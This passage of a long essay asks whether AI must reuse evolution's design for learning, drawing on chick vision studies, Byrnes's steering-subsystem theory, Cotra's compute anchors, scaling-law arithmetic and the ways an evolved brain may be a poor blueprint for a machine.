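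Vision transformers assume much less about images than convolutional networks do. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) trained them to treat images that occur within 300 milliseconds of each other as similar, which is useful because an object usually looks much the same a moment later. All the transformers did about as well as the chicks or better without built-in knowledge of objects or space, though the smallest did less well than the others. They scored 7.3% below a convolutional network trained in a similar way. That network's additional built-in assumptions may have helped it, but the study didn't establish the cause.

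The comparison favoured the networks in one respect. A network doesn't walk towards a screen, so the researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled pictures of both objects to read out the network's answer. In the main tests, the classifier saw 11 of the 12 ranges of views and was tested on the last, whereas the chicks had no labels and had seen only one range. When the classifier was also trained on one range, the networks' scores dropped but stayed well above chance, and the transformers still matched the chicks.

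The amount of data is also hard to match between the chicks and the transformers. The transformers learned from 80,000 images, a little over two hours of wandering at ten frames a second, and went through them 100 times, for a total of eight million presentations. The 2023 study estimates that a newborn's visual system processes about 430,000 images on its first day, or roughly three million in a week. On this rough count, the chicks and the transformers needed similar amounts of experience.

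Other results confirm that chicks need the right experience to recognise objects. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. Chicks also have trouble recognising objects if the object they grow up with moves too quickly or jerkily. These findings are hard to explain if chicks hatch with a finished understanding of objects.

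None of this refutes core knowledge. Recognising a shape from a new angle is only a small part of what Spelke describes, and the networks show that this ability can be learned, not that chicks learn it the same way. There is also good evidence that some perceptual preferences are innate. In 2005, Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything. The chicks preferred moving dots that traced the joints of a walking animal to dots that moved in other ways. A preference for things that move like animals is less than a concept of an agent, but it would direct a chick's attention to things it could learn that concept from.

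The networks also had no equivalent of imprinting, which makes a newly hatched chick want to stay close to one object and so gives it a reason to tell objects apart. The researchers had to give the networks that task.

### Rewards that steer a general learner

Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research, thinks inherited goals like this are the main thing AI researchers have neglected. He told Patel that machine learning tends to use mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token, while evolution may have built many specific goals that switch on at different stages of development and act as a curriculum. His account draws on Byrnes, who divides the brain into two parts.

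An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the brain as a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing very little and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth. It produces reflexes and sends the learning subsystem signals that mark things as good, bad or worth attention. On this view, people learn social skills and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering subsystems reward different things, though their learning subsystems are organised in much the same way.

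Fixed instincts can respond to things that no ancestor encountered, and Marblestone uses the example of a spider to explain Byrnes's account of how. When a small, dark thing runs towards someone, a primitive visual system in the midbrain detects it, and the person flinches and feels bad. Part of the learning subsystem learns to predict the flinch from the brain activity just before it. After some experience, the best predictor is the person's learned concept of a spider. The sentence "There's a spider on your back" also activates that concept, so the person flinches at the words, even though the genome could not have contained anything about English.

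Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors and suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of them. They would let a short inherited rule cover an unlimited number of later situations, which suits the small genome. Patel remarks that a reward function can be a single line of code, so a thousand reward functions would take up hardly any space.

The brain might also learn some of its first concepts with the help of inherited signals. Shimon Ullman and colleagues proposed in 2012 that infants have a simple detector for one thing making another move. The thing causing the movement is usually a hand, so the detector gives the infant examples for learning what hands look like. People generally look at what their hands are doing, so recognizing hands helps the infant learn to tell where someone is looking. If this is right, some knowledge of people that looks innate would be learned over several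 months from one innate cue.

According to Asterisk, a 2023 study of the mouse brain found that a disproportionate number of distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This suggests that these regions may contain many different inborn circuits, which would require many kinds of cell, whereas a general learner could repeat a few. But the hypothalamus also controls temperature, hunger and hormones, so it might need this variety for reasons unrelated to teaching the cortex.

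Songbirds provide clearer evidence that brains can generate complicated rewards. A young bird remembers an adult's song and practises until it can reproduce the song. Some of its dopamine neurons, which signal reward, respond to whether a note was closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The bird inherits this ability to evaluate its own practice without a score from anyone else.

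The details of Byrnes's theory are not well tested. Asterisk concedes that his proposals about particular circuits are not fully worked out, and says that checking them might take large brain-mapping projects. The theory also doesn't fully explain how fast humans learn. Rewards can make a child listen to a teacher, but the child still needs a learning algorithm that can make sense of a lesson heard only once. Byrnes and Marblestone assume that the cortex has a powerful learning algorithm.

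### What a few megabytes could contain

Most of the genome is not about the brain, so the part that specifies how people learn must be much smaller than the genome's 775 megabytes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a figure of 7.5 megabytes, about 1% of the genome, in a discussion with the writer Scott Alexander. Alexander had asked why engineers couldn't study how evolution produced human morality and build AI with the same design. Yudkowsky replied that nothing like current methods would work. He said that training a huge network to reduce its errors would not produce anything like a person with 7.5 megabytes of brain-wiring information and a childhood.

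Byrnes thought this missed Alexander's point that engineers would write those megabytes themselves. In his view, they contain the sort of thing AI programmers already put in their code: learning algorithms, the network layout, settings that vary with place and time, and the reward function. The rest would cover reflexes and functions such as regulating the heart. He wasn't sure what Yudkowsky had in mind instead but wondered if it was millions of individual connection strengths.

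The arithmetic favours Byrnes's description. A store of 7.5 megabytes would hold fewer than four million connection strengths at two bytes each, or one for every 27 million synapses. The genome might specify some small inborn circuits that precisely, but it can't specify the whole brain that way. The same space would hold nearly 200,000 lines of ordinary computer code, at 40 characters a line. Patel's thousand reward functions would use about half a percent of that.

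Yudkowsky still has a point about difficulty, because even a short program can be very hard to find. An engineer who knows that a program contains a reward function still doesn't know what the function is, and training a network towards some other goal won't reveal it. Whether pre-training on human writing could supply some of what is missing is a separate question, since the people who wrote it already have the inherited part.

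### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the most important thing people have is a better way of learning. In November 2025 he told Patel that current models generalise "dramatically worse than people", meaning they are much worse at applying what they learned to new cases.

He accepts that evolution may have given people strong priors for vision, hearing and movement, because their ancestors needed these for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers that at five he loved cars and could already recognise them well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home. An inherited prior for vision could explain that. But it is hard to see how people could have inherited one for mathematics or programming, which no distant ancestor needed. If people also learn those quickly and reliably, he argues,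 they probably just have "better machine learning, period".

Patel objected that models are already better than the average person at mathematics and coding. Sutskever agreed that they are more skilled but said people are still better at learning. His argument depends on this reply, which fits Chollet's distinction between skill and speed of learning.

Independent evidence for a general learning algorithm comes from an experiment on ferrets that Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported in 2000. Surgery shortly after birth had redirected signals from the ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and the animals could use that part to respond to light as something seen. Cortex that can learn to process either sight or sound presumably isn't following a detailed inherited plan for one of them.

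However, this evidence comes from ferrets, and Marblestone thinks a mouse's cortex is also much like a human's. Mice don't learn algebra, so if all mammals share the basic algorithm, something else must explain why people can learn mathematics, such as a much larger cortex, different rewards or the help of teachers. If people instead have an algorithm of their own, the similarity of mammalian brains doesn't help identify it.

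Recently invented skills may also depend on priors that evolved long before them. Mathematics draws on a sense of quantity and space that many animals have, and programming draws on language and planning. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading, another recent invention, takes over a part of the visual system that evolved to recognise other things. People also invented mathematical notation and programming languages for their own use and kept the versions that learners could cope with, so even a new subject can suit the brain people already had.

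It also isn't obvious that people learn mathematics especially quickly. Most children spend more than a thousand hours on it at school, and many adults can't add fractions. That is far less practice than a language model gets, but people learn to walk and talk more easily, as we would expect if inherited priors matter a good deal. Sutskever's argument therefore makes a general algorithm more likely, but it doesn't show that such an algorithm accounts for most of people's advantage.

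He and Marblestone also disagree less than it first appears. Sutskever explains the teenage driver partly by a "value function", a running sense of how well things are going, which lets the driver correct mistakes without waiting for a teacher's feedback. Byrnes's Thought Assessors would play a similar role. But Sutskever thinks a value function only speeds up learning that could happen without it, and he regards the difference in generalisation as more fundamental. He told Patel that he has ideas about the principle behind that difference but can't discuss them freely, so outsiders have nothing specific to test.

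Even if he is right, the second premise still holds. A general learning algorithm is as much a product of evolution as a fear of spiders, since the genome is the only plausible source from which a newborn brain could get it. His argument does narrow the premise, because it implies that people evolved a good way to learn but not much knowledge of particular subjects.

The third premise is harder to defend, because engineers might discover a single principle without copying a brain. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that it can be done. But he says each neuron may do more computing than researchers think, in which case a machine that learned the same way might need much more hardware.

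A short genetic recipe for learning could still be hard to find. Scientists have published the full human genome sequence, which fits on a memory stick, but nobody can yet work out from it what the genome specifies about how people learn.

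## Whether training on human data can stand in for evolution

Engineers can't yet read the design of human learning from the genome, but they could try to repeat the evolutionary search that produced it. A computer could simulate a population of brains, let each one learn, keep the most capable, vary them and start again. According to the third premise, evolution's result would take a lot of resources to find again. Repeating evolution is the most literal way to do so, and researchers have estimated how much computation it would take.

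### The cost of running evolution again

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, count only the period since nervous systems appeared, because engineers have electric power and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They start by estimating the number of neurons alive at any one time. If the world's 10¹⁹ insects each have as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they have 10²⁴ in total. Shulman and Bostrom raise this to 10²⁵ to include other animals.

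They then imagine a computer that simulates a billion years of this activity in one year. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time, and the most detailed models take around ten billion. They conclude that the computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The lower figure looks like a mistake, since even the crudest models they mention, at about one operation per neuron per second, would require 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶, and they thought that even another century of progress at the usual pace would not close the gap.

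Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020, as part of a forecast of when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to a summary by the research institute Epoch AI, she assumed that the average ancestor did as much computing as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. That gives about 10⁴¹ operations in total since the first neurons. Shulman and Bostrom give speeds rather than totals, but a computer running at 10³⁴ operations a second for a year would perform about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, so Cotra's estimate is close to the corrected low end of theirs.

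Evolution was only one of the yardsticks in Cotra's forecast. Several others are based on a network that does about as much computing as a human brain. The amount of computing needed to train that network depends on the "horizon", which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations needed | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
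| One person's brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-like network, horizon of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all these estimates are much too low.

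Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, almost 17 orders of magnitude fewer than the evolution estimate of 10⁴¹. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, puts recent growth in training computation at 3.6 times a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 30 years, and spending on chips and electricity probably can't keep multiplying for that long.

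A deliberate search could take much less computation than evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and that mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. They say that avoiding such waste could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Cotra's figure would still be far out of reach after a reduction of 5 orders of magnitude, but after a reduction of 25, a home computer could do the work in a day. So the estimate rules out copying evolution faithfully, but leaves the amount of computation a more efficient search would need almost completely uncertain.

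The estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate animals' bodies and surroundings, which natural evolution did not require. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that these would have to be realistic, and suggest that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning might work better than an imitation of nature. Using real robots would avoid the simulation, but they would have to operate in real time, and the search might then take millions of years.

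### Why human existence doesn't show that the search was easy

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that if evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence, competent engineers should be able to do it too. This argument assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the possibility that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, anyone who wonders how often intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did. Its evolution on our planet therefore doesn't tell us how likely it was, just as interviewing only lottery winners wouldn't tell us the odds of winning.

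This selection effect could strengthen the third premise. The figure of 10⁴¹ covers the computation for one planet where evolution produced intelligent life. If evolution fails to do so on nearly all planets, an engineer who simulated one Earth would probably get no intelligent life, and might have to simulate an enormous number of Earths. The estimate therefore isn't an upper limit on the computation needed to repeat evolution.

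How much people can infer from their own existence depends on an unsettled problem in philosophy. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this setup and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of your group of observers. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% would be if it landed tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, so the two effects cancel out and the odds are even.

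Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, the existence of people is no evidence of whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Adding the Self-Indication Assumption makes easy evolution overwhelmingly more likely, because easy evolution would produce far more observers. But this conclusion comes almost entirely from the assumption, and even very strong biological evidence against easy evolution would not overturn it. The assumption would also make you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, if you had given that idea any chance beforehand. Many people find this hard to accept, so it seems unwise to base an engineering forecast on the assumption.

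The biological record is more informative. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools, and crows and elephants did so independently. The selection effect can't explain this, since people would exist to ask the question even if octopuses were stupid. It therefore can't be wildly improbable for animals with simple nervous systems to evolve into ones that learn well. However, the first nervous system may have been a fluke, and no other living line has gone from the intelligence of a crow to that of a human.

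The timing of human evolution is also evidence of how hard it was. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. If human evolution had needed many very unlikely steps, most planets that completed them would have done so only shortly before becoming uninhabitable. Robin Hanson calculated that with seven such steps, only 21% of those planets would have finished as early as the Earth did. The same reasoning suggests that at most one of the steps came in the 6 million years since human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, which fits Sutton and Zador's view that most of what was hard to evolve is older than humanity. But these models count a step as hard only if it would usually take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime. A step that took selection a few million years doesn't count, although an engineer might need a lot of resources to repeat it.

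### Pre-training as a substitute

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 conversation with Patel, Karpathy called pre-training a "crappy evolution". Pre-training avoids repeating evolution's search by imitating documents from the internet. He said the network picks up knowledge and also develops internal circuits for recognising and continuing patterns, including patterns that first appear in the prompt. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep those circuits, which he calls a "cognitive core".

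His own early work shows why a learner needs such a starting point. At OpenAI he worked on a project called Universe, in which an agent with a keyboard and mouse was supposed to learn to use web pages by trial and error. Random typing and clicking almost never earned a reward, so the agent had nothing to learn from. Developers now successfully train agents for the same kind of work by starting with a language model. Patel makes a similar point about the current use of reinforcement learning, which works only if the model already has some chance of producing a correct answer. Pre-training gives an agent a starting point, as inheritance does for a colt, which would take much longer to learn to walk if it began with random muscle movements.

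Pope (2023) compares the two processes differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as people did once they had culture. He says that in evolution, each animal starts learning from scratch and loses what it has learned when it dies. Selection then makes one small change to the species. He assumes that a human brain updates itself twice a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion times for every step evolution takes.

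AI developers, by contrast, use most of their computation to train one large model, and they keep the result. Pope therefore thinks training resembles a lifetime. In his view, the closest thing to evolution is the developers' search for good network designs and settings, and he doubts that OpenAI used as much computation on that search for GPT-4 as on the final training run. Patel reached much the same view from the small size of the genome.

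Pope estimates that if even one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns survives in its culture, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as the genome does. These numbers are guesses, but they help explain why a library is a better source of knowledge than a genome. A model trained on human writing gets much of what people learn through school and reading, but it doesn't directly get what makes a child able to benefit from school.

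Karpathy agreed when Patel suggested that evolution had found a learning algorithm rather than a set of finished weights. They still disagree about how much of such an algorithm pre-training produces. Patel thinks models are still poor learners, since they need so much teaching for each new skill. He also notes that freely available models are only about four months behind the best private ones. Competitors can train on a model's answers, but they can't get its developer's settings and training methods from those answers, so he concludes that data accounts for most of the recent progress. The short delay might also mean that useful methods leak quickly, through published papers and staff who change jobs.

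### How a slow process can produce a fast learner

Very slow training can still produce something that learns quickly. Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in 2018 with meta-reinforcement learning, in which a network practises on many related tasks until it becomes good at learning new ones. In one kind of task, the network chose repeatedly between two options that rewarded it with different probabilities, which changed from one task to the next. The network could remember its earlier choices and the rewards they had brought.

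Ordinary reinforcement learning slowly adjusted the network's weights over many tasks so that it earned more per task. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new machines. It still found the better one within a few tries, because each result changed the network's internal activity and so changed its next choice. Slow training had produced a network that could learn quickly without changing its weights.

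Wang and colleagues also recreated an experiment the psychologist Harry Harlow ran with monkeys in the 1940s. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. The food stayed with the same object for several trials, then Harlow replaced both objects. At first the monkeys learned each pair slowly. After hundreds of pairs they needed only one trial, because if their first choice was empty, they knew the food was under the other object. The artificial network learned to do the same with pictures.

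The network had to learn, during each task, whatever differed between tasks but stayed constant within a task. Stephens's analysis of natural selection gives the same condition for learning, with generations in place of tasks.

The resulting speed depends on new tasks being like the old ones. Harlow's monkeys would have done badly if he had started moving the food at random. What looks like a better way of learning may also just be better preparation. Pope describes a well-known meta-learning method that used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer one. Other researchers later removed almost all of the inner learning and got about the same performance, so most of the benefit must already have been in the network before it was given the new task.

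Language models acquire a similar ability without anyone designing tasks to teach it. Each document in the training data has its own names, subject and style. If the first page of a story names the captain Orla, a model that uses this will predict later pages better than one that doesn't. Pre-training therefore rewards a model for learning from the earlier parts of a document. When a prompt then gives a few examples of an unfamiliar task, such as invented words with their meanings, the model will often continue correctly although its weights haven't changed. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described it as an inner loop inside the outer loop of pre-training.

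Nobody fully understands how in-context learning works. Karpathy mentions a study in which researchers gave a network pairs of numbers that lay on a straight line and asked it to complete another pair. They found something inside the network resembling gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error that developers use to train networks.

Patel compared how much information a model stores per token from its training data and from its prompt. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its weights hold about 0.07 bits per training token. When it reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of temporary memory per token, or 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the prompt to working memory. The ratio exaggerates the difference in what the model learns, because identifying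 a token in Llama 3's vocabulary takes only about 17 bits and the rest of the 320 kilobytes holds the model's intermediate results. But it helps explain why a model answers questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in its prompt.

Training a learner on text also takes relatively little computation. Evolution gets little more than one result from each life, the number of offspring. A model that predicts text gets a score on every token. In Cotra's estimates, going from the shortest horizon to the longest multiplies the computation needed for training by about 100,000. Text prediction avoids much of this increase, but it mainly rewards learning that helps within a document, not over months of practice. That may be why GPT-6 Astra could work out an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game in a few moves but kept nothing in its weights afterwards.

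GPT-3 could already learn some tasks from a few examples, and training it took about 10²³ operations, 18 orders of magnitude fewer than Cotra's estimate for evolution. The third premise is therefore wrong if it means that engineers can't build a fast learner of any kind without using about as much computation as evolution did. But GPT-3 depended on billions of pages written by people whose brains had already evolved, and the 10²³ operations don't include the computation it took to produce those people. Training on human data works by building on human cognition, which is the approach the original argument supports. It also hasn't yet produced a learner that can pick up a trade over several months as a person does, and nobody knows how much computation that would take.

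### Whether larger models would need less data

Astral Codex Ten reports that better training methods made each unit of computation about three times as productive every year, whereas Cotra had assumed a gain of 30% a year. It gives this as the main reason her forecast for human-level AI, centred on the 2050s, now looks too late. But a model can train with less computation and still need as much experience, and Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years.

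One possible remedy is to make the models bigger. Patel puts the largest models at roughly 5 trillion parameters and the human brain at 100 trillion synapses, and larger models do learn more from each token. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a scaling law, a formula that makes it possible to calculate how much this would help:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the model's average error in predicting the next token, *N* is its number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are constants fitted to real training runs, with α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Too few parameters and too little data each add a separate amount to the error.

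Suppose a developer starts with the best possible model for a given amount of computation, and then adds parameters in order to save data:

1. The computation for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. For a fixed amount, the error is lowest when α × *A*/*N*^α equals β × *B*/*D*^β. The parameter term is then 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term.
2. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term falls to zero. The data term can therefore grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total error.
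3. The data term is proportional to 1/*D*^0.28, so the developer can divide the number of tokens by 1.82^(1/0.28), which is about 8.5.

The same method gives the saving for smaller increases in size.

| Parameters multiplied by | Data needed divided by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 |
| Unlimited | 8.5 |

On Patel's figures, a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be 20 times as large as today's largest and would need between a fifth and a quarter as much data. This reduction is tiny compared with the gap between a leading model and an eighteen-year-old, since the model has had at least 50,000 times as much language. Patel, who rounds the limit on this reduction to a factor of ten, concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

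The exact constants make little difference. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which lower the maximum saving to a factor of about seven.

The amount of data the model starts with, relative to its size, matters much more. Companies often train a fairly small model on far more text than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) say in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that token counts can reach 2,000 times the number of parameters, compared with about 20 times for the best use of computation. The 2022 constants imply that a model with unlimited parameters could match one trained on 100 times the recommended number of tokens per parameter while using about 1/200 of the data. Most of that saving comes from no longer using extra data to make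 up for the model's small size. Patel's figures for the largest models, about 5 trillion parameters and tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, put them much closer to the recommended ratio, so the lower limit is a better guide for them.

The formula also assumes that every token is new. A developer who is short of text can train on the same text several times. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that about four passes were almost as good as having four times as much text, but that further passes helped less and less.

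Kim and colleagues tested how much more computation could improve models trained on only 200 million tokens, about as much language as Patel's eighteen-year-old has encountered. With the usual methods, making too many passes through the text or adding too many parameters eventually made the models worse, because they fitted the details of the training text too closely. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. So a developer with so little text couldn't get the saving from unlimited parameters just by building a bigger model.

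Two old techniques helped a lot. One is weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero and discourages it from memorising its data. The best setting for the larger models was more than 30 times the usual one. With it, bigger models again did better than smaller ones, though the fitted curve soon flattens, and the error of the 1.4-billion-parameter model was already close to the curve's limit. The other technique was to train several models separately and average their predictions. Averaging three 300-million-parameter models gave a lower error than the researchers predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

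Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual methods would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result from combining the techniques. That result is extrapolated to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. They got a larger gain when they gave existing models further training on mathematical text. Several models trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on the full 73 billion, which they describe as a 17.5-fold improvement. They also trained a single small model to imitate eight others of the same size, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging, so the final model doesn't have to use much compute to run.

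Even multiplying the 5.17 by the 8.5 from the scaling law would give a total saving of only about 44 times, which would reduce a gap of 50,000 to about 1,100. That product overstates the total, because both savings come partly from larger models. The scaling law measures error on ordinary text, while the gap between people and models varies greatly from skill to skill. Still, size and better use of the same data don't seem nearly enough to explain how people learn.

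Even so, a much better method may not be hard to find. Until recently, developers who wanted a better model could collect more text, so they had little reason to economise. According to Kim and colleagues, computation for pre-training is growing fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by only 3%. Developers now have a strong reason to look for methods that need less data, and the first gains came from techniques that had been available for decades. The slow learning of current models is therefore only modest evidence for the third premise, because engineers have only recently begun searching for a better way to learn.

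### One training run for many copies

Slow learning may not matter much if, as Patel argues, a company can spread the cost of one training run over billions of sessions. Nobody can copy a person's skills into another brain, so each of 50,000 trainee accountants has to learn accounting separately. If a model needs 50,000 times as much language as a person, running 50,000 copies brings the number of training words per worker down to the human level. Patel points to the rising revenue of AI companies as a sign that this trade-off is worthwhile.

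This works best where practice material is easy to produce. In mathematics and programming, where checking is automatic, a model can attempt the same problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person. Astral Codex Ten wrote in February 2026 that models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take several hours, and were about to reach tasks that take a full day. Models made this progress while still needing more experience than people do to learn.

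But copying saves money only when many copies need the same lesson. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, a blog post about the interview, Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy on using coding agents for his project nanochat. Karpathy found them very good at routine code that is common on the internet, but they kept misinterpreting his own code because it was arranged in an unusual way and they had memorized the usual way too well. Coding agents have improved a great deal since October 2025, so they might now do better on nanochat, but no company will pay hundreds of experts to teach a model one programmer's habits.

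In robotics, by contrast, the obstacle is training the first capable robot. If one robot could do a wide range of housework, its maker could put the same software in millions of others. But developers can't download billions of hours of physical experience the way they download text, and the demonstrations they have collected so far haven't been enough. Patel thinks robots would already be doing useful work throughout the economy if AI learned to control them as quickly as people do. Self-driving cars suggest that copying can eventually work in the physical world too, after a company has collected data for years.

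Learning on the job is even harder to cover in advance. Karpathy compares the agents companies want to an employee or intern. He said in 2025 that agents couldn't yet do such a job, partly because "you can't just tell them something and they'll remember it". A new employee finds out over several months which customers pay late and which colleague knows how the old database works. A company can put such facts in a model's prompt, and that is often enough. Notes are less useful for a skill that takes months of practice, because reading them doesn't replace the practice.

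If developers found a way for models to keep what they learn at work, copying would become more valuable, because one copy's experience could improve all the others. A thousand interns can't pool what they have learned as easily. But much of what a copy learned in one office would be useful only there, and the copy would have to learn it from the few months of experience the office could provide.

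## Why an evolved brain may be a poor blueprint for a machine

The fourth premise is that building on a working solution is wiser than starting afresh if that solution would be hard to find again. This is good advice only if the old solution suits the new problem. The counterargument rests on three separate claims about why the human brain may be a poor model for a machine: natural selection favoured reproduction rather than intelligence, it could only modify brains that already existed, and it worked under limits that machines do not share.

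*The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (2026) makes a version of the counterargument. It treats the human brain as one solution to general intelligence, shaped by the demands of survival and the chemistry of living cells. It concludes that engineers should copy the functions that brains compute rather than the machinery that computes them. A designer might, for example, copy the ability to predict what happens next without copying neurons.

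### Reproduction and old parts

Intelligence spreads through a population only if its benefits to survival and reproduction outweigh its drawbacks. The fruit flies that learned well but competed badly for food show one such drawback. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that bats that hunt in open air have relatively small brains. These bats need a lot of food but face few mental challenges.

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an essay on forecasting AI, Kokotajlo suggests that most of the human brain's complexity may serve to keep people pursuing goals that lead to reproduction, rather than to make them intelligent. A brilliant animal with no interest in food or mates would leave no descendants. A designer who copied the whole brain would therefore copy hunger and sexual jealousy too. But if Byrnes and Marblestone are right that inherited rewards also steer learning, a designer can't remove all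 of these drives and expect the rest of the system to learn as well as before.

Natural selection also can't scrap a design and start again, because the animals at every intermediate stage have to survive. It can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse, even if a large change might improve it. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix, which can become dangerously infected. People might be better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection can't gradually eliminate it.

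The human eye has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in the retina. Octopus eyes evolved separately, with the fibres behind, and have no blind spot. Camera designers can see that the blind spot isn't worth copying, but nobody understands the cortex well enough to tell which of its features are flaws. A close copy would therefore include evolution's accidents along with whatever makes people learn quickly.

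Even useful mutations spread slowly. In a calculation that Bostrom and Sandberg cite, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from 0.01% of the population to half of it. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so selection has had little time to adapt brains to reading, and even less to adapt them to programming.

### Energy, speed and growth

The brain accounts for about 2% of the body's mass but 20% of its energy use, according to *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on hardware modelled on the brain. A resting adult uses about 100 watts, so the brain uses about 20 watts. One Nvidia H100, a chip used to train many language models, can draw 700 watts, and a large training run uses thousands of chips. A company that can supply that much power may not need its machines to be as energy-efficient as the brain.

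Most neurons can fire at most a few hundred times a second, and they usually fire far less often because each signal takes energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the cortex has enough energy for an average of less than one signal per neuron per second. A computer chip goes through about three billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times the top rate of a neuron. One cycle does much less than one neuron's signal, and the brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once, so the chip isn't ten million times as powerful. But it can carry out a long chain of steps, one after another, in the time a person needs for a few.

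A brain also has to grow from a single cell. Robitzski (2017), in *Artificial intelligence pioneers need to stop obsessing over themselves*, points out that the brain is full of mechanisms for assembling itself in the womb and repairing itself later, which a factory-built machine doesn't need. The machine's designers can also specify every connection on a chip, whereas the human genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. But if Zador is right that the genomic bottleneck favours general rules over details, designers who remove that limit may have to encourage general rules another way.

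Many textbooks say the width of the birth canal also limits brain size at birth. Walking upright required a narrow pelvis, they explain, so babies have to be born before their heads grow too large. Bostrom and Sandberg accept this explanation, but Holly Dunsworth and colleagues challenged it in 2012. They argued that birth happens when the fetus needs more energy than the mother can supply, which is when her metabolic rate reaches roughly double its usual resting level. In 2015, Anna Warrener and colleagues found that women with wider hips use no more energy to walk or run, which casts doubt on the need for a narrow pelvis. Whichever explanation is correct, the limit doesn't apply to machines. It also doesn't directly limit adult brains, because most of the brain's growth happens after birth.

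### Limited time, computation and communication

These facts explain why brains are small and economical, but not why people learn quickly. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) traces fast learning and several other human traits to three limits: people have little time, each person has only one brain to think with, and nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another.

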